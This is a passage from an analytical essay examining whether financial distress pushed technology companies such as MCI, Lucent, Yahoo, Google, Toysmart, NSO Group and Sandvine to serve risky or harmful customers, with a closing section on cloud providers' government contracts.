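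Pressure came from other carriers and from inside the profession. The London Internet Exchange, through which many providers pass traffic to one another, backed Spamhaus. Its regulation officer, Malcolm Hutty, said in remarks carried by ISPreview that providers who flout shared standards may find others unwilling to work with them, and that other providers' goodwill is "more valuable than any one customer could ever be". Some anti-spam campaigners prepared an ethics complaint against Cerf, who had just shared computing's highest award. McWilliams (2005) reported in *A Weblog About Topics and Issues Discussed in the Book Spam Kings* that, according to people close to MCI, the company had told Send-Safe's web host to drop the site or lose its own service.

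Send-Safe moved to a Russian host and then to Lycos's free web pages, but Lycos evicted it after about six hours. In The Register's *Send-Safe spam tool gang evicted by MCI* (2005), Linford said that MCI had not changed its policy but had found the pressure "too much to handle". Cerf told McWilliams that MCI was always ready to examine and adapt its acceptable-use policy, but did not say whether it had done so.

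SWREG, a smaller company based in Britain, was more candid about why it did business with Send-Safe. It handled Send-Safe's online payments even though its own terms prohibited the sale of spam software. Its head, Steve Lee, told McWilliams, "The problem we have is that it is good money". He added that spam had become less of an issue for SWREG, so it had less incentive to pull such products. SWREG nevertheless closed Send-Safe's shop, and a US company took over the orders.

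### Suppliers that lent to weak customers

The companies that sold equipment to the carriers made their riskiest decisions during the boom. Suppliers such as Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, lent telephone and internet companies the money to buy their switches and cables, a practice known as vendor financing. According to RCR Wireless' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers*, Lucent's head of customer finance for North America told a 1998 conference that a supplier is usually the "lender of last resort" for start-up wireless carriers, which means it lends when nobody else will. Tech Monitor called Lucent the most aggressive of the suppliers that courted start-ups this way.

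As of 30 September 2000, Lucent had promised its customers $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, of which they had used $2.0 billion, according to Lucent's *Form 10-K* (2001). A year later it had cut its promises to $5.3 billion, but the amount in use, and so at risk, had grown by half to $3.0 billion. This happened while the industry was collapsing, largely because Lucent still had to keep promises it had made in the boom.

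Lucent set aside $500 million for bad debts and customer loans in the year to September 2000, $2.2 billion in the next year and $1.3 billion in the year after that, a total of $4.0 billion, according to its *Annual Report 2002* (2002). Some of this covered ordinary unpaid bills. By September 2002 it had set aside about $950 million against the $1.1 billion of loans and guarantees still in use, so it expected to lose most of that money. About $1.3 billion of the 2001 amount was for three projects, including Winstar, an American carrier that filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and One.Tel, an Australian phone company that failed the following month. Winstar's estate later won a $244 million judgment against Lucent, according to CFO.

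Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival, also extended $150 million in credit to NETtel Communications, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. Two months later, the best offer for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

The suppliers were under pressure to sell even though the industry was growing. Kevin Buehler of the consultancy McKinsey told Peterson, in *Vendor finance*, that lending was rational to some extent because suppliers were competing for the next generation of equipment sales. At Lucent, sales targets and bonuses also put pressure on individual staff. The SEC (2004), the US markets regulator, alleged that Lucent had improperly booked about $1.15 billion of revenue in the year to September 2000. It accused staff of offering customers side agreements, credits and other incentives in at least ten transactions, partly to meet internal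 sales targets or earn bonuses. It also alleged that they hid some of these incentives from the finance department. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the charges and paid $25 million for failing to cooperate.

These side agreements resemble pink contracts in that staff privately gave a customer terms that the company's own controls did not allow. But a start-up that cannot repay a loan costs its supplier money, which gives the supplier a reason to be careful that a carrier does not have with a spammer who pays on time. The crash therefore made suppliers choosier. Lucent declined to fund an expansion by Jato, a broadband start-up that already had a $50 million credit line, unless Jato could raise more from shareholders, and eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* reports that Jato closed at the end of 2000. In 2001 Lucent reorganised around the large, established carriers that could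 pay.

### Yahoo's adult store

Yahoo was the most visited website in 2001, but it was losing advertisers, who had provided 90% of its revenue the year before. On 11 April it reported first-quarter revenue of $180.2 million, down 22% from $230.8 million a year earlier, according to *Yahoo Cleans House* (Bernard, 2001). It lost $11.5 million in the quarter, compared with a profit of $67.6 million a year earlier. The same day, it said it would cut 12% of its 3,510 staff.

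The same day, the Los Angeles Times reported that Yahoo had expanded its online sales of pornographic videos. The Irish Times' *Yahoo opens X-rated store* said that the store offered thousands of films and that Yahoo had quietly enlarged and relaunched it in recent weeks, as part of a company-wide effort to make up for the drop in advertising. It attributed the move to "the desperation of Internet companies to find new sources of revenue".

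Yahoo's 2% commission on each sale could not have done much to offset its lost revenue. Quarterly revenue had fallen by about $50 million, and replacing that from commissions alone would have required $2.5 billion in video sales every quarter. Jeff Mallett, Yahoo's president, called the revenue trivial. But merchants told the Los Angeles Times (*Public Outcry Scuttles Yahoo's Plans for Porn*) that Yahoo had bigger ambitions. Its staff had gone to an adult-industry trade show in Las Vegas in January and discussed interviews and profiles of performers that film companies would supply. Such pages could have attracted visitors and advertising worth far more than the commissions.

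The dates conflict with the downturn explanation. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (2001) reported that the plans had been in preparation for 18 months and that Yahoo had made them partly because of a sharp downturn in advertising. But 18 months before April 2001 was October 1999, when there was no downturn. Yahoo's revenue was still rising in the second quarter of 2000, when it reached $273 million (Yahoo, 2001). *After Complaints, Yahoo to Close Access to Pornographic Sites* (Hansell, 2001) reported that Yahoo had sold a limited range of adult titles through its ordinary video store for at least 18 months and had accepted advertisements for pornographic sites since 1997. Mallett said such businesses had never supplied more than 10% of Yahoo's revenue and now supplied far less.

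Yahoo therefore decided to deal with pornographers during the boom. If Yahoo loosened its policy in the slump, it did so by promoting them harder, and the timing of that fits the slump better. Yahoo opened a separate "Adult and Erotica" section in December 2000, a month before the trade show. Mallett disputed even this, saying in CBS News' *Yahoo! Backs Down On Porn* (2001) that Yahoo had not significantly increased its adult offerings, but had put them in their own category and tightened the checks that kept children out. Buyers did have to prove their age with a credit card. The merchants described months of talks about larger projects, which makes it more likely that falling sales sped up an existing plan.

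Yahoo gave up its pornography business on Friday 13 April 2001, two days after the newspaper's report. Mallett said the company had received 100,000 emails of complaint. An alliance of anti-pornography campaigners led by the American Family Association, a Christian organisation, had prompted many of them. The association was also preparing a website called "Stop Yahoo". Yahoo closed the store, barred adult goods from its auctions and classified advertisements, and stopped accepting new advertisements for pornographic sites. It also planned to make such sites harder to find through its search engine. These restrictions were stricter than any Yahoo had applied since 1997.

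Yahoo's weak finances probably made it retreat faster. It was losing advertising from dot-com companies and needed traditional businesses to replace them. David Marks, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Bernard that the association with pornography could have scared those advertisers away. John Corcoran, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that a company with falling revenue and departing managers did not need the distraction. The shortage of money gave Yahoo a reason to sell more pornography, and a stronger reason to stop once the public found out. PSINet was not under the same pressure to drop spammers, because its income did not depend on what the general public thought of it.

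During the same slump, the portals Excite and Lycos accepted pornographic advertisements, while Microsoft's MSN and America Online did not. However, MSN still sent people who searched for sexual terms to a search engine run by WebPower, which bought all of Yahoo's pornography-related advertising space. Microsoft and America Online were financially stronger than Excite, but four companies are too few to show that this explains their different choices.

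The ban did not visibly reduce Yahoo's revenue, which was $182.2 million in the second quarter of 2001, slightly more than in the first (Yahoo, 2001). A year after the ban, advertising was still weak, but Fox News' *Weak advertising has Yahoo posting 6th straight loss* reported stronger growth in fees for services that had been free, such as dating advertisements, and in paid search listings, which another company, Overture, supplied.

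### Google and the data left over from searches

Paid search listings also rescued Google. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that the crash pushed Google into using records of people's behaviour to sell advertising.

In Zuboff's account, Google at first used the data that searches leave behind, such as the wording of a query and the links a person clicks, only to improve its search engine. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, distrusted advertising, and had written in 1998 that search engines funded by it would be biased towards advertisers. After the crash, investors wanted Google, which was popular but had little income, to show how it would make a profit. Google then began using its stored data to predict which advertisements a person would click on. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for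 data that a company collects beyond what it needs to improve its service. She sees the discovery that this surplus could be sold as the origin of a new kind of capitalism, which other companies later copied. She thinks the technology made this possible but not inevitable, and that a financial emergency led the founders to set their principles aside.

The order of events supports part of this. Google lost about $15 million on revenue of $19 million in 2000. In October of that year, after the market had fallen, it launched AdWords, which sold small text advertisements beside search results. It made its first annual profit in 2001. In 2002 it began to rank advertisements partly by how often people clicked on them, using behavioural data to raise income.

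Companies were selling search advertising and tracking people for advertising before the crash, which weakens the claim that the crash led to these practices. Google was already selling some advertisements in early 2000, and GoTo.com, which later became Overture, had been selling places in search results since 1998. In 1999 the advertising company DoubleClick bought Abacus Direct, which held records of catalogue purchases, and planned to link named shoppers to records of what they did online. It dropped the plan in March 2000 after protests and a federal inquiry. Even if Google had never needed money, a competitor might well have developed the same methods.

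Early AdWords mostly matched advertisements to the words of a search rather than to what Google had learned about the person searching. Zuboff relies partly on a Google patent application for building profiles of users to target advertising, but Google filed it at the end of 2003, when its annual revenue was above $1 billion. Google started targeting advertisements by people's browsing in 2009, during a recession but with profits in the billions. In 2016, a good year for the company, it removed from its privacy policy a promise not to combine DoubleClick's browsing records with information identifying a person without that person's consent. The crash may explain why Google took up advertising so quickly, but it does not explain why Google made much greater use of personal data later, when it was already rich.

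In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a 2019 review in the magazine *The Baffler*, the critic Evgeny Morozov objected more broadly that Zuboff does not test her account against simpler explanations, above all that Google was pursuing profit and fighting off competitors as large companies usually do. On that view, a crash affects when a company exploits its data, but a company that can profit from its data will do so sooner or later. Google's history cannot settle the matter, because we cannot observe what the company would have done without the crash.

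### Toysmart's customer list

Toysmart, an online toy shop mostly owned by Disney, is a clearer example of financial distress. It stopped trading in May 2000, and its creditors forced it into bankruptcy the next month. The assets it advertised for sale included its customer list, which held names, addresses, shopping preferences and, for some families, children's names and birthdays. Toysmart had promised in its privacy policy never to share such information with a third party.

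Toysmart is the extreme case of a company near failure because it had no future customers to lose by breaking that promise. Its creditors would receive the money from selling the list, and the families on it would bear any harm.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued in July 2000, arguing that selling the list after making that promise would be deceptive. It soon agreed to a settlement that would have allowed the list to be sold only with the whole business, to a company in a related trade that accepted the privacy policy. Attorneys general from about 40 states objected that the word "never" in the promise ruled out even this sale. The bankruptcy judge declined to approve conditions for a sale when there was no buyer. Early in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed, which gave the creditors some money without passing the data to anyone.

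Congress changed bankruptcy law in 2005 to deal with such cases. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids passing on personal information, a sale that breaks the policy now needs a court's approval, and the court must first have an independent ombudsman appointed to advise it on customers' privacy. The restriction does not apply if the company's policy reserved the right to sell customer data while it was still in business.

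## Surveillance sellers in financial trouble, 2008 to 2026

Like Toysmart's creditors, who hoped to make money from something the company had promised never to sell, the creditors of NSO Group hoped in 2021 to profit from sales that the company had reason to refuse. NSO, an Israeli company that sells phone-hacking software to governments, was running out of cash. According to the managers of the fund that owned it, the only new customers available were governments that NSO's own reviewers had flagged as risky. The chief executive, the lenders and the fund's managers argued over whether to sell to them. Part of the argument is in the files of a Tel Aviv court, which show what each side wanted and the reasons it gave.

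### A purchase on credit

NSO's main product, Pegasus, copies the contents of a phone, including encrypted messages, and can switch on its microphone and camera. In 2019 two of NSO's founders, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie, bought the company back from the American private equity firm Francisco Partners, with help from Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm. The deal valued NSO at more than $1 billion. According to Globes' *Squabbling threatens NSO sale*, Novalpina invested $290 million, Hulio's group contributed $100 million in shares, and banks lent $400 million. Most later reports put the debt at about $500 million.

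The debt belonged to a holding company above NSO, so NSO could later describe it as somebody else's. But the holding company needed NSO's profits to pay the interest, which Globes put at an estimated $65 million a year. NSO's core business had operating income of $45 million in the first nine months of 2021, according to Bloomberg News' *NSO Group Burned Up Most of Its Cash* (2021). At that rate it would have made $60 million that year, too little to cover the interest.

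| Period | NSO's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About $250m |
| 2019 | Slightly above $290m |
| 2020 | $225m to $243m |
| January to September 2021 | $176m |

The Media Line's *Israel’s NSO Group at Risk of Defaulting on Debt of $500 Million* attributes the lower figure for 2020 to a person who spoke to Bloomberg and the higher one to the credit rating agency Moody's. Moody's counted more than 60 customers in over 35 countries.

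NSO's own decisions to cut off customers explain part of the fall after 2019. Bloomberg's source said that since that year NSO had cut off at least seven customers, whose contracts had together brought in $80 million to $100 million a year. That is about 30% of NSO's 2019 revenue and more than the yearly interest on its debt. NSO later said it had ended ten contracts in recent years over credible allegations or proof of abuse. The estimate of lost revenue comes from one unnamed person who knew about talks to sell NSO, and a seller has reason to make the company look principled. If the estimate is roughly right, NSO gave up revenue that would have kept it solvent.

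NSO was in a strong position when it dropped these customers, but it was also under growing scrutiny. Facebook sued it in 2019 for using WhatsApp to hack about 1,400 people. Novalpina had promised stronger governance and more openness when it bought NSO, but Amnesty International (2021) wrote that many of these promises remained unfulfilled two years later.

Losing those customers was only one of the drains on NSO's cash. In 2020 it drew all of a $30 million bank credit line and used nearly half of it for a $15 million payment to shareholders, which also helped finance new investments. It was spending heavily on technology to take control of hostile drones and on a data-analysis product, hoping these would let it move away from Pegasus. The unit that ran Pegasus began 2021 with $44 million in cash and had $16 million left by the end of September.

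### The blacklist came second

In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation of governments that had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians. In London court filings, the fund's managers said NSO had signed no new Pegasus customers since that month, The Wire reported, citing the Financial Times. An NSO spokesperson rejected the filings and said its products were still in strong demand.

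On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. According to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), officials were to handle applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse them. The listing cuts the company off from American equipment and services, and serves as a warning to banks and investors against dealing with it. It imposes no fine and does not stop foreign governments from buying Pegasus.

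NSO's troubles started before the listing, though 9to5Mac's *iPhone spyware maker NSO struggled to make payroll* (2022) dates them from it. NSO had borrowed $10 million to pay its staff in October. Its third-quarter revenue was 4.4% lower than a year before, and its operating profit was down 24%.

The listing made NSO's bad financial position much worse. Later in November Moody's cut the company's rating by two levels to Caa2, eight levels below investment grade. Globes' *Moody's* (2021) reported the agency's warning that NSO might not survive if its lenders insisted on repayment. Isaac Benbenisti, whom NSO had chosen as its next chief executive, resigned before he started. Traders were offering 60 to 70 cents for each dollar of the debt. The fund's managers told the London court that NSO could not service its debts by the end of the year and had entered into a forbearance, an agreement in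 which lenders hold off from enforcing a loan. NSO eventually defaulted.

NSO was in financial distress in a year when investors were investing heavily in other technology firms. Lenders had agreed to the debt that caused this distress when NSO's revenue was near its peak.

### Who wanted the risky customers

By then Novalpina no longer ran the fund that owned 70% of NSO. Its three partners had fallen out, and the fund's investors, who included public pension funds from Oregon and Alaska, replaced them in 2021 with Berkeley Research Group (BRG), an American consultancy. BRG's job was to find out what the fund owned and save what it could.

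According to the Financial Times, Hulio told BRG's team at a meeting in New York that NSO might miss its November payroll, and asked why it should not start selling to risky customers again. ArnoldIT's *NSO Group* (2022) quotes the newspaper's description of the plan, which was to "reassemble a defunct internal committee and approve sales" to customers whom NSO's checks had marked as "elevated risk". Hulio was therefore proposing to revive one of the company's own safeguards with its approval already assumed. BRG's lawyers refused. Hulio then suggested moving the code and the engineers to a newly named company, which would not be on the blacklist and might belong to a large American defence contractor.

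Cheslow (2022), in *Battle over future of spytech firm NSO*, reviewed hundreds of pages of Tel Aviv court papers for AFP and concluded that creditors had pushed NSO to keep selling Pegasus to "elevated risk" countries. The main evidence is a letter that the creditors' lawyers sent to BRG on 10 December 2021, five weeks after the blacklisting. The Financial Times also saw the letter, and Swissinfo reprinted its report as *Credit Suisse pushed for spyware sales at NSO despite US blacklisting*. The lawyers represented holders of more than 75% of the loans. Two people with knowledge of the matter said these lenders included the bank Credit Suisse, which had helped to raise the money in 2019, and the hedge fund Senator.

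The lenders wrote that they understood the need for caution. But NSO had told them that BRG was stopping it from winning new customers, and they said this had "deepened the company's current liquidity crisis". They wanted NSO to resume normal operations "with proper oversight", but did not explicitly ask for sales to risky governments.

In its reply, BRG said NSO's managers had conceded that every possible new booking for Pegasus since July had come from the elevated-risk group, which apparently included at least one customer that had already misused the software. If so, lenders who asked for new customers were in effect asking for risky ones, whether or not they meant to. A person close to NSO said BRG's claim was false, and NSO said it was still winning business after careful checks.

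The two accounts describe different stages of one dispute. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s Why the World’s Most Infamous Spyware Maker Is Broke*, summarizing the Financial Times report, Hulio told the creditors after the meeting that BRG's refusal had hurt the company. Hulio was therefore the more likely source of the idea, and the lenders were its most powerful supporters, although they may have been anxious about new sales before he spoke to them.

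The date of the New York meeting is less certain. The Financial Times puts it in November, and Gizmodo puts it shortly before the blacklisting on 3 November. If both are right, it took place on 1 or 2 November. Globes describes a New York meeting between Hulio, Benbenisti and BRG before the end of October, which may be the same one. If Hulio made the proposal before 3 November, the sanction cannot have prompted it. Even if the meeting came later, the company was already short of cash.

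### Why the owner refused

BRG did not rule out all new customers. It refused to approve sales to elevated-risk customers "without a thorough governance review", but a member of its legal team told AFP that nobody would block sales to democratic countries. BRG argued that NSO had to deal with the problems that had put it on the blacklist, and more sales of the same kind would have done little to get it removed.

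BRG also lacked the information to judge what it was being asked to approve. It controlled the holding company's board but not the board of the Israeli company that made and sold Pegasus, and that company's managers refused to show it the full accounts. Some of NSO's information was classified, so the managers needed the Israeli defence ministry's permission to share it with a foreign investor, and apparently they never got it. Without an internal review, BRG would have been endorsing sales it could not check.

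BRG also had a financial reason to refuse. In the worked example of the risky customer, the owners of a failing company take the gamble because their lenders will bear most of the loss. At NSO the lenders wanted to take the risk and the owner refused. BRG had told the London court that the shares were "valueless", so money from new customers would have gone to the lenders first, while BRG and its investors would have shared the blame for any scandal. The lenders could recover more of their money with every sale, and they had kept their names out of the letter. Once a company owes more than it is worth, its lenders are in much the same position as owners usually are, because they gain from the next sale and much of the harm from a bad one falls on others.

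BRG also wanted to protect NSO's drone company, Convexum. It was asking the Tel Aviv court to separate Convexum and two other subsidiaries from the group before the Pegasus scandal damaged them, while the creditors wanted to sell everything together. According to Globes, BRG lent NSO $10 million at the end of October on condition that the money went to Convexum. The Financial Times reported a $10 million loan for October's wages. These may well be the same loan, since money for Convexum would free other cash for salaries.

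So BRG had little to lose by refusing. An owner whose shares were still worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have had much more to lose, and this case doesn't show what such an owner would have done.

It is also unclear how far the refusal bound NSO, because BRG could veto only the sales it knew about. In May 2022 BRG's lawyers told members of the European Parliament that NSO's managers had "ignored and/or frustrated" its questions about whether the company was acting lawfully. In the letter, which Slashdot's *NSO Group Keeping Owners 'in the Dark', Manager Says* excerpts from the Financial Times, they also raised concerns that the managers might be hiding continuing activities from BRG.

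### New owners, familiar targets

In January 2022 a group of investors called Integrity offered to put $300 million into NSO and sell only to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Hulio's group would have kept 30%, and part of the dividends would have gone toward repaying the debt by 2029. The deal did not go through. Later that year the American defence contractor L3Harris explored buying NSO's technology but withdrew after the White House objected. In August Hulio stepped down as chief executive, and NSO cut about 100 jobs and said it would focus on NATO countries.

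According to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*, the lenders foreclosed on NSO's parent company in 2023 and Lavie became the majority owner. In 2025 a group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought the company. A spokesperson told heise that Israel's defence ministry would continue to supervise it (*US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*). David Friedman, US ambassador to Israel in Donald Trump's first term, became chairman. Kabri reported in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that managers hoped the sale would help get NSO off the blacklist.

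NSO has lobbied to get off the list. It spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). That is less than a tenth of what the customers it dropped had reportedly paid in a single year. NSO was still on the list in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026).

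Hills pointed out in *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* that the report leaves out how many customers NSO rejected or cut off for abuse, which earlier editions had included. Outsiders have therefore lost one of their few ways of checking NSO's choice of customers. The omission does not prove that NSO has stopped refusing customers, but it is odd for a company that is asking officials to trust its judgement.

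Governments have meanwhile kept using Pegasus against critics. In *Targeting Democracy* (2026), the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that Pegasus was used in 2026 to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. Otto (2026), in *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*, reported that it was the second confirmed Pegasus infection in Serbia that year. NSO says that it sells only to governments. The Serbian infections show that neither the sanction nor two changes of ownership had ended this kind of use, but they don't show that the new owners loosened any restrictions, because the contract behind the infections may be years old.

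NSO has always said that its customers run Pegasus and that it cannot see what they collect. In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had "had full access" to what the previous Polish government gathered by spying on the opposition (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO did not respond to requests for comment. Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents showed that the company ran the systems that deliver the spyware and monitored customers' installations. If that is right, NSO is in a far better position to enforce its rules than it has claimed, and it is harder to blame customers alone for abuse.

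The Polish spying also happened during NSO's prosperous years, as did the sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two of the governments that made NSO notorious. NSO took on risky customers while it was growing, gave some of them up after publicity and lawsuits, and considered going back when it ran short of money.

Lawsuits have cost NSO less than once seemed likely. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages in 2025, but the judge cut the total to about $4 million, under 2% of NSO's 2020 revenue (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of breaking the order, but in October the judge found the evidence too thin because WhatsApp had held back details of how it detects spyware (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies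 WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

### Sandvine leaves 56 countries

In 2017, while it still held its stake in NSO, Francisco Partners bought Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment that inspects traffic on internet and telephone networks. It merged Sandvine with a similar company. Carriers use such equipment to manage congestion and bill customers. A government can use it to block websites or to redirect a person's phone to a page that installs spyware.

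During Belarus's disputed presidential election in August 2020, the authorities cut off much of the country's internet. Bloomberg reported that they had used Sandvine equipment, which reached Belarus through a Russian contractor in a $2.5 million deal. Sandvine at first defended itself, and one of its executives told staff that it did not want to play the world's police. In September it cancelled the deal, saying that Belarus had violated human rights by using its products to obstruct the flow of information, and that this ended the licence. Money is an unlikely motive for the original sale, since $2.5 million would have made little difference to a company that Francisco Partners had bought for more than C$500 million.

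Sandvine's problems in Egypt lasted longer. In 2018 the Citizen Lab reported that Sandvine devices on Egyptian networks were redirecting people to advertisements and cryptocurrency-mining scripts. Sandvine disputed the findings. In September 2023 the Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to install Predator, a spyware rival to Pegasus, on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who planned to run for president. It concluded with high confidence that a Sandvine device on the network had redirected his phone to the spyware. Sandvine continued to do business in Egypt.

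The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 for supplying Egypt with technology that the government used for mass monitoring and censorship. Later that year Sandvine's lenders took control of it from Francisco Partners. In September Sandvine announced that it had left 32 countries, was leaving 24 more, and would serve democracies in future. The department removed it from the list in October. Officials cited the withdrawals, a new business ethics committee, the addition of human rights experts to the company's leadership, and a promise to spend part of its profits on protecting human rights. In November Sandvine sought protection from its creditors in a Canadian court, and in 2025 the business became AppLogic Networks.

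Sandvine was in financial distress and under sanction at the same time, and the sanction probably made the distress worse, so their effects are hard to separate. The sanction is still the better explanation for the stricter policy, because a company short of money has no reason to abandon paying customers in 56 countries. The timing also fits. Sandvine had stayed in Egypt despite two reports about the country over five years, but it announced a withdrawal within seven months of the listing. It also made the kinds of changes that American officials could reward.

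Financial distress may have helped indirectly by changing Sandvine's owners. The lenders who took over the damaged business in 2024 had no past decisions to defend. They also had a better reason to comply than NSO's lenders, who had been told there were no respectable new customers to find. Most of Sandvine's market was ordinary carriers, many in rich democracies, and the company could hope to keep them if it regained access to American suppliers.

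The department removed Sandvine from the list while the company was still leaving 24 of the countries. The threat of being listed again is the main thing holding a company to such a promise, and it works only if officials notice a breach. Removal from the list did not restore Sandvine's finances either, since the company was in court a month later.

### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture that built telephone networks for carriers, sold Iran a monitoring centre in 2008, a system that lets the authorities listen to and record calls. The sale became a scandal in June 2009, when Iranians were protesting against a disputed presidential election and the Wall Street Journal reported that Western equipment was helping the government spy on them. The company said its system could intercept only local voice calls and denied supplying any means of inspecting internet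 traffic.

The company made an operating loss of about €300 million in 2008 on sales of about €15 billion. It was still cutting thousands of jobs after the merger that had created it, and a recession was beginning. These conditions are consistent with the explanation that it sold surveillance equipment to a repressive government because it was desperate.

But the sale looks like ordinary trade. Most countries, including those of the European Union, require telephone companies to let the police intercept calls with legal authority, so firms that build networks routinely supply the means to do it. Siemens had sold monitoring centres before the joint venture existed. There is no sign that Nokia Siemens had a rule against such sales, or against selling to Iran, to relax when its losses grew.

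The company sold the whole monitoring business to Perusa, a Munich investment firm, at the end of March 2009, more than two months before the protests, so publicity about Iran cannot explain the decision. Financial pressure might, since companies that are cutting costs often shed small units. An executive, Barry French, gave a different reason to the European Parliament in 2010. He said that monitoring centres carried human rights risks that the company was not well placed to deal with, and that police and intelligence agencies were not its usual customers. French was speaking after a year of criticism, when human rights was the more attractive reason to give. The company could have had both motives.

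The sale relieved Nokia Siemens of the risk, but it did not shut down the monitoring centres. Perusa's new company, Trovicor, continued the business. In 2011 Bloomberg reported that Trovicor had maintained a system in Bahrain, and that interrogators had used intercepts from it while beating a detained activist.

### Owners, committees, licences and lenders

BRG's veto is the only restraint in these cases that is on record as having blocked specific sales when money was short. BRG was an outsider that had arrived a few weeks earlier and had nothing to gain. Francisco Partners owned NSO and Sandvine during many of the sales that later caused scandals, and it could expect to profit when it sold the two companies. Who holds a veto, and how much their shares are worth, seems to matter more than whether a veto exists.

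NSO's internal committee had stopped meeting when it was most needed. Its earlier work was still of some use, because it had sorted customers by risk and BRG used one of its categories to refuse them. But the committee had no power of its own, since the chief executive could leave it idle and then reassemble it to approve a sale.

NSO cannot sell Pegasus abroad without approval from Israel's defence ministry. The ministry's export licences did not depend on NSO's finances, so they should have been the most reliable check on its sales. But the ministry approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda, according to Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now, whom Panagiotopoulos cites. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used access to Pegasus as a tool of diplomacy. A ministry that licenses sales for diplomatic gain will approve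 some customers that a cautious company would refuse. The secrecy around licensing also helped keep BRG uninformed.

The ministry became stricter after the American blacklisting. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in November 2021 that the ministry had cut the list of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber products from 102 to 37, leaving out Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. NSO lost potential sales when it most needed them, and neither Hulio nor the lenders could overrule the ministry's decision.

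The Entity List worked well on Sandvine and less well on NSO, which has responded mostly with lobbying and new owners. An interagency committee that includes the Commerce, State and Defense departments reviews requests to leave the list, so the result depends partly on who is in office. Panagiotopoulos suggests that NSO's American owners could make the listing irrelevant by turning NSO into an American company, because the list applies only to foreign ones.

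Creditors had the weakest reasons to care who the customers were. Bankrupt airlines improve their service to win back customers, but the people targeted with Pegasus were not NSO's customers, so its lenders had no such reason to protect them. NSO's lenders asked for more sales. Sandvine's lenders accepted far fewer sales after a government made that a condition of staying in the American market.

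None of these restraints applies to engineers after they leave. Jim Lewis, a Washington cybersecurity expert, told The Record that if NSO went out of business, its staff would build the same products elsewhere. He compared acting against NSO to "having a boat with 10 holes in it and plugging one."

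## Cloud companies and government customers, 2018 to 2025

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, could lose almost any single customer without serious financial harm, unlike NSO and Sandvine. They rent out computing power and data storage, and since 2018 all three have faced protests over how police forces, armies or intelligence agencies use these services. Their cloud sales grew quickly in most of those years and much more slowly in 2022 and 2023, so one can check whether their rules on government customers loosened when growth slowed.

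The growth and operating results below come from the companies' published accounts. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, and the company does not publish a profit figure for Azure, its cloud platform.

| Year | Google Cloud | Amazon Web Services | Azure | Decisions about government customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +44%, lost $4.3bn | +47%, made $7.3bn | +91% | Google gives up Project Maven and makes its weapons pledge |
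| 2019 | +53%, lost $4.6bn | +37%, made $9.2bn | +72% | |
| 2020 | +46%, lost $5.6bn | +30%, made $13.5bn | +56% | Amazon pauses police use of its face recognition |
| 2021 | +47%, lost $3.1bn | +37%, made $18.5bn | +50% | Google and Amazon win Nimbus; Amazon extends its pause |
| 2022 | +37%, lost $3.0bn | +29%, made $22.8bn | +45% | Microsoft restricts its own face recognition |
| 2023 | +26%, made $1.7bn | +13%, made $24.6bn | +29% | |
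| 2024 | +31%, made $6.1bn | +19%, made $39.8bn | +30% | |
| 2025 | +36%, made $13.9bn | +20%, made $45.6bn | +34% | Google drops its pledge; Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit |

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published its first AI principles, according to Associated Press' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

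Google promised not to build AI for weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Diane Greene (2018), the head of Google Cloud, told customers that Google would now pass up certain types of government contract.

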